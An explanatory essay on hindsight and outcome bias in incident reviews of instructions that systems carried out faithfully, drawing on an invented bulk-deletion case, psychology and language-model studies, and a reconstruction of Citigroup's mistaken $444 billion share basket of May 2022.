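# Hindsight bias in judging whether an instruction was obviously anomalous

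## What the reviewer has to judge, and what the system could not know

Hindsight bias is the tendency, once people know an outcome, to judge it more foreseeable than it was. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s. It matters in reviews of accidents where no component failed and a computer system caused a disaster by carrying out an instruction exactly as its operator specified. The reviewers, who all know the outcome, have to decide whether the instruction looked wrong when it arrived and whether a checker, human or AI, would have caught it.

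In an invented case, an operator at a hosting company submits an order to delete 400 databases, with a ticket that reads "retire old test copies". The system confirms that the operator has the right to delete databases and that all 400 identifiers exist, then deletes the databases. But the operator had pasted in the wrong list, and the databases held the live records of paying customers. Two weeks later, a review concludes that the order was "obviously wrong" and that any sensible check would have stopped it.

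That verdict conflates three questions: whether the order was unusual, whether it was mistaken, and whether anyone could have told when it arrived that it was a mistake and not just a large clear-out.

An instruction is unusual if its size, target, timing or kind is rare, even if its author meant it. The company can settle this from its logs by counting how often operators had ordered deletions on that scale. An instruction is mistaken if its author did not intend its effect, even if it looks ordinary. Logs rarely settle this, and the best evidence is usually the operator's own account of which databases were meant to be deleted. Whether anyone could have told the difference depends on the information the system had at the time: a list of identifiers, a ticket, a set of permissions, perhaps a history of earlier deletions. The reviewers know both the operator's intention and the outcome, but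 the system had the intention only so far as the order expressed it, and the outcome had not happened yet.

An instruction can be unusual, mistaken, both, or neither. Bank transfers include examples of all four.

| | Intended | Mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| **Unusual** | A couple sends $310,000 to a lawyer to buy a house, the largest transfer they have ever made. | A customer leaves out the decimal point and pays a plumber $18,000 instead of $180. |
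| **Ordinary** | A tenant pays the monthly rent. | A tenant pays the usual rent on the usual day, but to the previous landlord, whose details are still in the app. |

A bank that checks only the size of a payment will stop the legitimate house purchase along with the mistaken overpayment to the plumber, and it will let the rent go to the wrong landlord. Calling the deletion order "obviously wrong" treats it like the plumber's payment, as both unusual and mistaken. That may be right, though if the company deletes test copies by the hundred every quarter, the order was not even unusual. But "obviously wrong" also implies that a checker could have told this order from an unusual but correct one, and an order can be both unusual and mistaken even if no checker could have done so.

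### Incident files hold only the mistaken column

Suppose the same operator had intentionally deleted 380 databases in March. That deletion caused no outage, so nobody opened a file on it. Someone reviewing the deletion of 400 databases would have extensive records of that incident but no record of the March deletion.

Reviews usually follow bad outcomes. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, remark that people do not usually set up commissions of inquiry into policy decisions that turn out well. Cook, a physician, argues in *How Complex Systems Fail* that every action taken by the people who run hazardous systems is a gamble. After an accident, everyone can see that the action was a gamble, and a poor one, but few people notice that the successes came from gambles too.

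Even the cases in the mistaken column are only partly recorded. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes the route into a public database of AI incidents as a funnel. The harm has to be detectable, somebody has to recognise it as an AI failure, and a record has to survive and reach a person who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, which must fit its scope. The biases at these stages multiply, so acute and dramatic harm to vocal, well-resourced victims is the most likely to reach the database. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which draws on 1,901 AI incidents, lists as a limitation that incident databases rely on media coverage and miss unreported incidents.

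The FAA, the US aviation regulator, funds a confidential system through which pilots and air traffic controllers voluntarily report incidents, including ones that harmed nobody. It cautions that the reports represent only a portion of similar events. It recommends using them to identify hazards, but generally advises against using them to work out distributions or trends.

For instructions that a system carried out faithfully, this filtering probably skews the record toward unusual ones. Large instructions tend to do large damage, and their size often makes them unusual. When rent goes to the old landlord, a phone call gets it back and nobody records the mistake in a database. So a person who learns about mistakes from incident files will overestimate how often mistaken instructions look odd, and will hardly ever see an odd instruction that somebody intended.

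### Hindsight bias, outcome bias and the curse of knowledge

Knowing the outcome affects a reviewer in more than one way. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012), a review of the psychological research, gives the example of a voter who thought in August 2008 that Barack Obama had about a 60% chance of winning the US presidency. After the victory, the voter can no longer recover that earlier uncertainty and concludes that the chance must have been at least 80%.

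Roese and Vohs divide the bias into three parts, and the deletion can illustrate all of them:

- **Memory distortion** ("I said it would happen"). The colleague who approved the ticket remembers having had doubts about it, although the approval took twenty seconds and carried no comment.
- **Inevitability** ("It had to happen"). A reviewer decides that a company whose operators paste in lists of identifiers was bound to lose customer data sooner or later.
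- **Foreseeability** ("I knew it would happen"). The reviewer feels sure of being the sort of person who would have spotted the problem.

How the three parts of hindsight bias fit together is not settled. Roese and Vohs arrange them in levels, with foreseeability at the top, so that a person who believes the event was foreseeable will also tend to believe it was inevitable. They concede that the evidence for this arrangement is sparse. *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* presents a view in which the three are independent and can occur alone or together. On either view, a remedy for one may not correct the others. The timestamp on the approval corrects the colleague's memory, but it does little to reduce the reviewer's confidence that the signs were obvious.

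The bias also need not affect everyone the same way. Findings conflict on whether bad outcomes increase or decrease it. One explanation that Roese and Vohs discuss is that people who felt in control of what happened tend to say they could never have seen it coming, while bystanders tend to say they just knew. If that is right, we should expect the operator and the review panel to sincerely disagree about how obvious the mistake was.

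Outcome bias is a different error, in which people judge a decision as worse because it ended badly, even though the information available at the time was the same. Baron and Hershey isolated it by telling subjects the odds. The subjects thought less of a physician's decision to operate when the patient died, even though the stated risk of death was 8% either way. In the deletion case, a reviewer would show outcome bias if they correctly estimated that one bulk deletion in several thousand goes wrong, but condemned the decision to allow this one because it went wrong.

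Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch (2015), in *Looking back on the London Olympics*, describe hindsight bias as cognitive, because it concerns what people think was foreseeable, and outcome bias as evaluative, because it concerns what they think of the person who decided. They asked 282 people in Britain and Germany about the decision to give London the 2012 Games. Respondents' views of the decision were linked separately to how well they thought the Games went and to how foreseeable they thought that outcome was. There was no sign that opinions of the outcome affected views of the decision by changing how foreseeable the outcome seemed. The study is correlational and covers a single event with a good outcome, so it can't show that the two biases are always separate. It still gives reason to doubt that a reviewer who has dealt with hindsight bias has also dealt with outcome bias.

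Sometimes the outcome is fair evidence. Baron and Hershey point out that a judge often doesn't know what the decision maker knew, so a bad result may be evidence that the decision maker had grounds for worry and ignored them. This defence is weaker when the decision maker is an automated system with good logs. Reviewers can read the order, the permissions and the history that the system had, so they can learn little more from the outcome about what it knew. They can still use the outcome as one more case when estimating how often such orders go wrong.

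A reviewer may also have knowledge that the system lacked and that does not come from seeing the outcome. For example, a database administrator on the review panel might notice that most of the 400 identifiers begin with "px7" and know that this prefix marks live customer systems. The administrator knew this before the deletion, but the system did not know what the prefix meant. The administrator is then at risk of what Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, called the "curse of knowledge", in which better-informed people can't ignore what only they know when they predict the judgments of less-informed people. Their predictions fall between what the less-informed people would say and what they themselves believe. Camerer and colleagues treat hindsight bias as the same failure over time, with one's earlier self as the less-informed party.

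The two are easy to confuse in a review because both prompt the same exclamation, "How could they not have noticed?", which opens *The Hindsight Bias*, a chapter of a field guide to human error. Woods and Cook note in *Perspectives on Human Error* that many accident reports say, in effect, that all the relevant data were physically available to the people involved. Reviewers then assume that the significance of the data should have been clear. The "px7" prefix was physically available to the checker. To establish whether it meant anything to the checker, the reviewers need evidence about the checker, not their own reading of the list.

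### Turning "obvious" into something countable

It is easier to argue about a particular plausibility check than about whether "anyone" could have seen the mistake. A plausibility check is any rule, person or model that screens instructions for likely mistakes before execution. Three quantities describe how such a check would perform.

The base rate is the share of instructions of a given kind that are mistaken, such as the share of ordered bulk deletions that the operator did not intend. The hit rate is the share of mistaken instructions that the check flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of intended instructions that it flags.

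A rule could hold every order to delete more than 100 databases until a second person confirms it. It would have flagged the order for 400, and a review could truthfully say so, but it would also have flagged the order for 380 in March and every other planned clear-out of that size. Anyone who calls the order obviously wrong is in effect claiming that some practical check would catch most mistaken orders and have a low false-alarm rate. How low that rate must be depends on how common mistakes are. When they are rare, even a modest false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real catches, making the real ones hard to notice.

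The table shows why an incident file can't support that assertion. The hit rate comes from the mistaken column, the false-alarm rate comes from the intended column, and the base rate needs both. At best the file yields a hit rate, and only for the mistakes that became incidents. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) runs into the same problem when it tries to separate how often automated systems fail from how often their failures do harm. It recommends logs of near misses (failures that somebody caught before execution) and audit data from the organisations that run the systems. Those organisations also hold the records of intended deletions.

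### What depends on the verdict

The verdict assigns blame. In many countries, courts may judge defendants only on what they could reasonably have known when they acted, and Roese and Vohs cite a series of studies in which hindsight bias distorted that judgment. Managers who feel they could easily have predicted a bad result blame the employees who did not, and employees may then become wary of anything new. Camerer and colleagues expect hindsight bias to lead to people being punished too heavily for bad outcomes and rewarded too little for good ones.

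The reviewer's judgment also determines what the company builds next. According to Woods and Cook, once "human error" closes an investigation, the remaining options are to remove the culprits, retrain them or replace them with technology, and to issue new procedures to everyone else. Cook argues that such remedies usually make a system more complex and more tightly coupled, which creates new ways to fail, while the chance of an identical accident was already very low. Cook states this as a general maxim, without figures, and some checks added after accidents surely do work. But a company that has misjudged how visible a mistake was will have trouble picking the checks that work.

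Roese and Vohs say that knowledge gained afterwards is useful for planning but becomes a source of error when people use it to grade a past decision. The hosting company now knows that an operator can paste in the wrong list, and it may act on that whether or not it concludes that the order for 400 looked anomalous on the day. But what it should do depends on that conclusion. If the order stood out from the planned clear-outs, a check for odd orders is worth having. If it looked just like them, such a check will either hold up every clear-out or let the next wrong list through, and the money would be better spent on keeping deleted databases recoverable for a month.

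## Limiting what knowledge of the outcome does to the review

The panel deciding whether the order for 400 databases looked wrong already knows that the order wiped out customers' live records. Psychologists have measured how much knowing the outcome shifts people's judgement, and they have tried many ways to reduce this effect. Most of these methods fail, including the most obvious ones.

### How large the effect is

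Most experiments on hindsight bias copy the design of a 1975 paper by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, which a medical journal reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003). Subjects read a short passage about an obscure event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Fischhoff told each of the other groups that a different one of the four outcomes had happened, which was false for most of them. The group that read only the passage gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while the group told that the British had won gave it 57%.

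Knowing the outcome also changed which details of the passage people thought relevant, and this may be the more troublesome effect for a reviewer. Everyone on a panel that knows about the deletion will notice "px7" first, although before the deletion it was just a few characters at the start of some identifiers.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one successful replication of the experiment and two failed ones. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021) reports the successful one, which had 890 participants. One of the failed replications, with 431 people in Brazil, found no difference between the estimates of those who knew the outcome and those who did not.

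There is evidence for the bias beyond that one experiment. *Coping with Hindsight Bias in the Field* (Gordon, 2014), which surveys the research with courts, inquiries and company investigations in mind, describes two meta-analyses. The first, from 1991, found a persistent but rather small effect. The second, by Guilbault and colleagues in 2004, found a somewhat larger one, of about 0.39 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person who knows the outcome will give a higher estimate than a randomly chosen person who doesn't about 61% of the time.

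There are two reasons to expect hindsight bias to do more harm in an incident review. Gordon points out that a small shift in estimated probability can still reverse many decisions if they depend on a threshold, and "should somebody have stopped this?" is a threshold question. The bias also tends to be stronger for bad and surprising outcomes, which are the ones companies investigate.

Aiyer and colleagues (2023) repeated the first of Baron and Hershey's experiments on outcome bias, which was about medical decisions, and found the bias again. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) lists other areas where researchers have found it, including gambling, business decisions and ratings of professional footballers.

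Three studies come closer to what a review panel does. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) asked people whether a city should pay for a precaution against a flood. Some judged this beforehand, as if at a planning hearing, and about three quarters of them thought a flood too unlikely to justify the expense. Others read matching material as if at a trial after a flood, and a majority of them found the city negligent for making the same choice as most of the first group.

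Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases in which a patient had come to harm. They wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28 points. These reviewers were experts assessing their own speciality from the same facts, so the effect does not seem limited to students reading about Nepal.

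Under patent law, an invention can be patented only if it would not have been obvious to a skilled person at the time. In *Patently Non-Obvious*, Mandel (2006) gave mock jurors an inventor's problem and asked whether a solution would have been obvious. In one scenario, about a quarter of those who had not seen the invention said yes, compared with about three quarters of those who had. The jurors who had seen it knew the answer to a puzzle as well as how events turned out, so the study mixes hindsight bias with the curse of knowledge. The panel reviewing the deletion is in the same position because it has already seen the list that the operator meant to paste.

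### When a bad outcome is fair evidence

Some of this is learning, because a disaster is one more case to count when estimating how often such orders go wrong. A little arithmetic shows how much weight that one case should get.

Suppose the reviewers estimate the base rate of mistakes from *n* past orders. If their estimate is *p*, one more mistake raises it by (1 − *p*)/(*n* + 1), an increase that shrinks as the record grows.

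| Earlier orders on record | Estimate before the incident | Estimate after it |
|---|---|---|
| 10, of which 1 mistaken | 10% | 18% |
| 100, of which 1 mistaken | 1% | 2% |
| 1,000, of which 2 mistaken | 0.2% | 0.3% |

A company with good logs is near the bottom of this table. After the incident, it should consider bulk deletions slightly more dangerous than it did before.

The objection is stronger if the reviewers are unsure what kind of order they are dealing with. Suppose they think there is a 90% chance that orders with pasted lists are routine, with 1 in 1,000 going wrong, and a 10% chance that they are hazardous, with 1 in 50 going wrong. Their overall estimate of the risk is then 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2%, or 0.29%. A mistake is twenty times as likely if the orders are hazardous, so a single mistake raises the probability of "hazardous" from 10% to 69%. That large change is legitimate,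 but the estimated risk of the next such order is still only 1.4%. No single outcome could have raised it above 2%, because that was the worst rate the reviewers had thought possible. It is odd to call an order obviously wrong because of its kind when at least 98 of every 100 orders of that kind are fine.

In Fischhoff's experiment, the estimate rose from 34% to 57%. By the formula above, one observation justifies a jump of that size only if the first estimate rested on fewer than two earlier cases. That may be reasonable for somebody who knows nothing about wars in Nepal. The shift in the flood study can also be defended, at least in part, because a modest, justified change in the estimated risk could have changed many people's verdicts from "reasonable" to "negligent".

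But other experiments rule out that defence. Baron and Hershey told subjects the odds of death, so learning that the patient died gave them no new information about the risk. Fischhoff also asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome. Their answers should not have shifted at all, but Gordon notes that the bias still appeared. To isolate the bias in another way, Slovic and Fischhoff (1977) asked some subjects how likely a scientific result would be to recur if a first trial produced it, and told others that the first trial had produced it. Both groups were reasoning from the same first result, but those who were told it had happened thought it more likely to recur. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* records a successful replication of this with 608 people and an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations.

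In the deletion case, the extra mistake should affect how careful the reviewers decide to be next time, but not their finding on how the order looked when it arrived.

### What a review can do about it

In the studies that Gordon surveys, warning people about hindsight bias did not reduce it, although most panels start with such a reminder. Nor did explaining the bias in detail, telling people to disregard the outcome, paying them for accuracy, urging them to try harder, telling them that they would have to answer for their judgements, or showing them their errors before another round. Groups that had to argue until they agreed were as biased as individuals. Expertise may help a little. The 1991 meta-analysis found a somewhat smaller effect among people familiar with the subject, but it counted as familiar both experts and people who had merely witnessed the event in question.

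Gordon favours Fischhoff's explanation from the 1970s, that people automatically work an outcome into a story in which earlier events lead up to it. Once they have seen the connections, they can't unsee them, much as with an optical illusion. If that is right, effort and good faith won't prevent the bias, so the review has to control what people know and when they learn it.

The most direct way to limit hindsight bias is to give the order, as it arrived, to a first reader who doesn't know what happened. Gordon describes a training exercise she knows of through colleagues who served in Israeli intelligence. Many Israelis regard the surprise attack that opened the 1973 war as a gross intelligence failure, because the signs were there. In the exercise, trainee officers read disguised versions of the reports available before the attack and estimate how likely an attack is. Although they have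 all studied the 1973 failure, year after year they fail to predict the war. This is an anecdote with no published figures, but it illustrates the purpose of a blind reader.

Blinding a reviewer takes more than removing the outcome from the file. In *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) gave four language models three versions of the same 1,053 emergency cases, drawn from hospital records, and asked for a diagnosis. The models were right 25.4% of the time with a version rebuilt mainly from triage notes, 39.7% with a patient history that another model had summarized from the finished record, and 45.3% with the history from the hospital's discharge summary. When the researchers deleted every diagnostic term from all three versions, the gaps stayed the same. The later texts still contained words that hinted at the diagnosis, such as "melena", the black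 stools that point to bleeding in the gut.

The database has no doctor's notes from the moment the patient arrived, so some of those details may already have been known then. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat the gap as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight. Still, an incident report is also written by someone who knew the outcome and chose details accordingly. If a reviewer removed every mention of lost customer data from the report on the deletion, the remaining text would still focus on where the operator copied the list from and how the identifiers began.

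So the blind reader needs the original records. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give a strict example of this in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, which replayed hospital admissions to AI systems day by day. They labeled each piece of evidence with the day it became knowable. When the timing was unclear, they used the latest plausible day, so that any errors would withhold information rather than leak it. They also left out the clinicians' own opinions throughout. Keeping the file short probably helps too, since Gordon cites a study in which a longer description of events produced a stronger bias.

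The blind reader should then write down a judgement before learning the outcome. The reader might record whether to run the order, query it or refuse it, how likely the order is to be a mistake, and which feature prompted any doubt. The reader can't rely on memory instead. In another early experiment, Fischhoff and Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of coming political events and, once the outcomes were known, to recall their estimates. For the events that happened, people remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had.

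There is less reason to think that writing down a judgement protects later ones. In the experiments with feedback, people saw how far their reconstructions were from their true earlier estimates but did no better on the next set. It is safer to treat the first note as the finding on how the order looked and to put later comments in a separate document. Chen and colleagues did something similar when clinicians rated how AI systems had responded to corrections. They showed the clinicians the corrections only after locking the ratings.

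Often no blind reader is available, because everyone in the company has heard about the outage. People who know the outcome can still argue that other outcomes were possible. This technique has the most consistent support of those that change how people think about the case. Across several studies, people who listed other ways events could have turned out, or reasons they might have, showed less hindsight bias, although it did not disappear. They have to actually produce the list, since it made no difference when Kamin and Rachlinski merely asked some of their subjects to consider alternatives.

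The technique doesn't always reduce the bias. In one study a short list of alternatives reduced it but a long one increased it, probably because people who struggle to think of a tenth alternative conclude that there weren't many. In another study the technique had no effect on professional judges, and the paper raises the possibility that long practice in reasoning backwards had made them unwilling to consider hypotheticals. For the deletion, two or three concrete stories would be enough. Perhaps the 400 databases really were old test copies and the order freed up some storage, or perhaps the list was wrong but covered only machines that nobody used. Each story has to fit the order and the ticket exactly as they arrived. If one fits easily, that is some evidence that the order and the ticket weren't obviously alarming at the time.

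The last measure is to mix in cases that ended well. Even in a blind reading, someone who receives a single deletion order from the incident team will guess that it went badly. If the order for 400 arrives in a batch with the intentional deletion of 380 from March and a dozen others, the reader can't infer the outcome from having been asked to review it.

There is little direct evidence for this measure. Gordon suggests a related one, showing evaluators how similar events usually turned out before they judge the one in front of them, but as of 2014 nobody had developed such a method for hindsight. Gordon also warns that hindsight could influence which events people accept as similar. Mixing cases may not be enough on its own. In the anaesthetists' study, each reviewer rated a mixture of temporary and permanent injuries without knowing what the study was about, and the outcomes still influenced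 their ratings. Reviewers therefore also need to be kept from knowing how each case in the batch ended, so mixing can add to blinding but can't replace it.

### When the reviewer is a language model

Companies now also have language models read logs and draft incident reviews. A model has no reputation to protect, but this gives little reason to expect less hindsight bias, because the bias in people seems to have little to do with motives. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, mentions two earlier results. In a 2024 replication of a study on how hindsight affects judgements of legal responsibility, models showed much larger effects than people do. Matsuura and colleagues (2026) found that models' clinical judgements shifted towards hindsight when the models could see a patient's complete timeline.

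Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, found much less hindsight bias in newer models. The test used 90 everyday situations, each with two possible consequences. In separate sessions, models either estimated how likely a consequence was without knowing the outcome, or learned that it had happened and then estimated how likely it had been from the situation alone. Some prompts that revealed the outcome also told the model to set it aside. With that instruction, estimates from GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash were slightly lower than those made without knowing the outcome. Without the instruction, estimates were higher by 3.9 percentage points in Sonnet 5.5 and by 0.85 points in one setting of Gemini. Both differences are below 5 points, which Jhang had chosen in advance as the smallest difference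 that would matter.

This result is encouraging and differs from the human results, where such instructions achieve nothing. But everyday consequences are easier to set aside than a destroyed database, and the items were public, so the models may have seen them in training. The downward shift is also a warning that a model trying to set an outcome aside does not necessarily give the answer it would have given without knowing the outcome.

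Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, measured that discrepancy directly, though the information to be ignored was a person's race and gender rather than an outcome. They used decisions about matters such as loans and promotions. A model, unlike a person, can be asked again with the information removed, which shows what its blind answer would have been. GPT-4.1's answers differed from its blind answers by an average of 3.85 on a log-odds scale. The gap grew to 4.64 when the prompt told it to ignore race and gender, and to 9.24 when it had to estimate what it would have decided without knowing them. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller open model, showed the same pattern. These instructions partly reduced the systematic favouring of some groups, but they moved individual answers further from the blind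 ones.

The successful method let the model send a redacted version of the question to a fresh copy of itself and read the reply. The models seldom did this unprompted, and when told to ignore the information, they did so in only about a quarter to a third of cases. A review team can do it for them by opening a new session that contains the order and nothing about its consequences. This takes almost no effort, and the new session is blind to the outcome as long as the incident was not in the model's training data.

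A model sometimes has to know the outcome, for example to judge how much harm a decision could have done. Chen and colleagues gave a model the patient's final diagnosis, had it rate the decisions of clinical AI systems, and included four rules against hindsight in its prompt. Two of the rules were to judge each decision on the evidence available at the time and not to penalise a missed diagnosis before the evidence supported it. The model rated 50.0% of decisions as potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% based on the physicians' ratings. The physicians also knew the diagnosis, so the gap doesn't measure hindsight bias. But a model with sensible rules in its prompt can still be about twice as severe as the experts whose standard it is supposed to apply. Human raters also disagreed with each other in a pilot, where ten people with clinical backgrounds rated the same 50 errors for potential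 harm and agreed only slightly more often than would be expected by chance.

A model's review can also do harm later if another system treats its conclusions as lessons. Nakayashiki tested this with 256 invented tasks, each offering two tools with known records. In one task, the better tool had succeeded in 202 of its last 240 runs and the other in 145 of 240. An agent chose the better tool, which failed by bad luck. A model then wrote a lesson from that run, and a fresh session of the same model chose a tool for the next run, given both the full record and the lesson.

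One more failure should change almost nothing. By the arithmetic used earlier, it raises the better tool's failure rate from 15.8% to 16.2%, while the alternative fails about 40% of the time. But across eleven models, the fresh sessions switched to the worse tool in 11.6% of cases after reading the lesson, compared with 0.4% after reading an irrelevant note. Lucky successes did no comparable harm, since when the worse tool had happened to work, sessions chose it 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note.

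Models varied widely around this average. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never switched after the unlucky failure, while Qwen 3.8 Max switched in 39.1% of cases. The log's wording also seemed to matter. Most of the effect came from tasks where the log did not say that failures were independent of one another. In those tasks, a cautious reader might reasonably wonder whether the better tool had just broken.

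Nakayashiki offers a possible explanation, which the study did not test. The instruction for writing lessons from failed runs, taken from a published system, is to work out why the run failed and how to prevent it, which presupposes that something was done wrong. Many incident report templates presuppose the same. Adding a request to judge whether the decision was sound on what was known beforehand cut the rate of bad switches from 11.6% to 7.5%. Using a single neutral instruction for successes and failures, with explicit permission to say that nothing needs to change, cut it to 3.1%. Neither change worked for every model, and the study did not check whether they would also stop a model from learning when a tool really had broken. Even so, a "no change needed" box is easy to add to a template.

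Models, like people, find the decisive clue more easily when they can see all the evidence. Ling (2026), in *From Hindsight to Foresight*, compared two ways for a model to gather evidence about a patient. In the first, it requested information step by step without knowing what the answers would be. In the second, it saw the complete case except for the diagnosis and picked out the most useful facts. A fresh session then made a diagnosis from the collected facts. The diagnosis was right in 33.1% of cases after three step-by-step requests, and in 73.5% with three facts picked in retrospect. Some requests turned up nothing new, which explains part of the gap, but it was still about 30 percentage points when the number of facts was equal. In nearly two thirds of cases, the model had not obtained within six requests the fact it ranked first in retrospect.

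A model that reads the whole file on the deletion may well report that a checker needed only to look up the "px7" prefix in the customer register. Even if that lookup was available and would have settled the matter, Ling's evidence suggests that this is a poor guide to whether the same model would have thought to do it when given 400 identifiers and a ticket about old test copies.

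## Reconstructing what was visible: the Citigroup share order of May 2022

Someone who knows the outcome usually has to assemble the file that a blind reader will judge. A fixed procedure leaves that person fewer choices.

Dekker (2002), in *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents*, gives accident investigators such a procedure. Much of it guards against listing the clues that people missed. After an airliner turned towards the mountains near Cali, Colombia, and crashed in 1995, the manufacturer listed the instruments that would have shown the turn, including moving heading indicators and a display showing a bank of about 16 degrees. Dekker objects, as Woods and Cook do, that people who are busy with other things can miss available data. Dekker is also wary of sentences that begin "if only they had", which can help in designing precautions but don't explain why people acted as they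 did.

Dekker's investigator sets out the events in order, in the working language of the people involved, and splits them into episodes. For each episode, the investigator finds out how the world looked and what people were trying to do, and only then brings in psychological concepts. For an order that a system carried out faithfully, a shorter version will do:

1. Fix the moment of decision, to the minute if the logs allow it. If somebody had several chances to stop the order, treat each chance separately.
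2. List every person and system that handled the order, including those that only watched.
3. For each of them, write down what information existed at that moment, what their screen or input contained, how much of it they could have read in the time they had, and what they had the power to do.

In the deletion case, the company knew what "px7" meant, but the order contained only the identifiers. The colleague who approved it in twenty seconds had time to read only some of the 400 lines, but could have refused it. The deletion program read every line but could reject only identifiers that did not exist.

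Two British regulators have published enough about a mistaken share order at Citigroup to try the procedure on a real case. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees conduct in financial markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and large investment firms. They fined Citigroup's London trading company a total of £61.6 million. The regulators wrote the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) after the event to justify the penalties, so neither is a neutral record. But the notices give times, limits and the wording on the screen, and their accounts match on nearly all the facts.

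### What the trader saw

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, Citigroup received a request to sell futures on a world share index. To offset part of the risk, a London trader set out to sell $58 million of European shares as a basket, a group of shares traded together. One tool for working out the basket's contents was unavailable, so at 08:54 the trader entered the order directly into the order-entry system, PTE.

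PTE accepted either a dollar value or a number of units of the index, in separate fields. The trader typed 58 million into the quantity field. Each unit was worth $7,684.40, so PTE created a basket of 349 stocks in 13 countries worth about $444 billion, more than 7,600 times the intended amount.

The trader then checked the size in the "Value at Benchmark" field, which multiplies the quantity by a price. By default, that price is the previous day's close from an external data feed. The feed was unavailable, and PTE used −1 in place of the missing price, so the field showed −58,000,000. The trader was expecting 58 million and clicked "Execute". *The Citi fat finger fines ... and UI design*, a commentary by the law firm Linklaters, supposes that the minus sign was easy to overlook. It might even have looked right, because the order was a sale.

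With the feed down, this check was worse than none, because the field showed the quantity with a minus sign in front and so would have seemed to confirm any dollar amount typed into the wrong field. A correctly entered order would presumably have looked wrong, because the field would have shown about −7,500, the number of units that $58 million buys.

At 08:56 PTE opened a box headed "Trade Limit Warning". It contained 711 warnings and showed 18 lines at a time. The box mixed warnings about soft blocks, which the user could override, with 65 about hard blocks, which the user could not. Reading the whole list at two seconds a line would have taken nearly 24 minutes. Orders began reaching the next system at 08:56:40, so the trader dealt with this box and the one after it in about 40 seconds at most. Neither regulator mentions a deadline, and the trader could have taken longer, but PTE let users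 proceed without scrolling down.

One warning concerned the basket as a whole. Any basket worth more than $100 million triggered a soft block, and the warning normally stated the total, which Citigroup called the "wave notional". This time it read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found". According to the PRA, this warning was at the bottom of the 711-line list. Other fields on the PTE screen did show the correct total.

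Most of the other warnings were about orders in single stocks that exceeded $50 million or 30% of the stock's usual daily trading volume. The intended basket averaged about $166,000 per stock, so even one warning about the $50 million limit was good evidence of a mistake. Since such warnings made up much of the list, some were probably among the first 18 lines. But neither regulator reports which lines came first, and a screenshot of the box would help show what the trader could have seen.

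Some evidence suggests that traders had learned to ignore the box. After a smaller incident on the same desk in November 2020, a trader said that the pop-up appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. An internal audit that year found that nobody in the European business was monitoring whether overrides of soft blocks in PTE were appropriate. Linklaters suggests that letting people dismiss a long list of warnings with one click may itself have trained them to click. That is plausible, but the regulators don't report how often the box appeared or how often traders overrode it, so we can't judge how much attention one more appearance deserved.

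The box offered two choices, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all", and the trader chose the first. The hard blocks still cancelled any single-stock order worth more than $2 billion or for more than 200 million shares, which removed 58 orders worth $248 billion. The trader then clicked "OK" in a second box, headed "Final Trade Confirmation", which gave the number of remaining orders, 291, and their total value, about $196 billion.

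### From the confirmation to the market

The orders went to CitiSmart, Citigroup's trade execution system, which rejected seven of them because of missing data or markets closed for the holiday. The trader had selected an algorithm that spreads a sale over the day by splitting each order into slices, sized according to how heavily the stock usually trades at that hour. The system therefore began selling $189 billion of shares gradually.

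Over the next 14 minutes, four automatic controls suspended 242 orders. Some controls in CitiSmart respond to the rate at which orders arrive and others to market prices. One of the four suspended a stock when its price had moved too far, but it caught only eight orders, partly because the firm had loosened it in 2020. The FCA sets out what happened to the basket at each stage:

| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
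|---|---|---|
| Basket created in PTE | 349 | $444bn |
| Cancelled by hard blocks | 58 | $248bn |
| Sent to CitiSmart | 291 | $196bn |
| Turned away by CitiSmart | 7 | $7bn |
| Accepted for execution | 284 | $189bn |
| Suspended during execution | 242 | $163bn |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6bn |

The last two values do not quite add up to $189 billion, and the notice doesn't explain the difference. The table also doesn't show which orders the sales came from. CitiSmart had sold shares under 283 of the 284 orders by the time the trader cancelled them, so most of the suspensions came after some selling. In all, it sold $1.4 billion of shares, less than 1% of what it had accepted.

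Within six seconds of the first orders arriving, CitiSmart produced 284 alerts, one for each order, because each was above $25 million. The alerts did not stop any orders, and they appeared on a screen that the Algorithmic Service Desk normally monitored. That desk was on scheduled leave and had handed over to the Electronic Execution desk at 08:48, eight minutes before the trader saw the first pop-up. The Electronic Execution desk mainly handled orders from outside clients and did not ordinarily monitor suspensions of the bank's own orders.

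The desk did not pass on the alerts. An index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and the desk was soon answering clients' questions about the fall. Its staff called other trading desks and checked newswires to find out why it was happening. They did not learn that Citigroup was involved until a senior manager told them, after the trader had cancelled the order.

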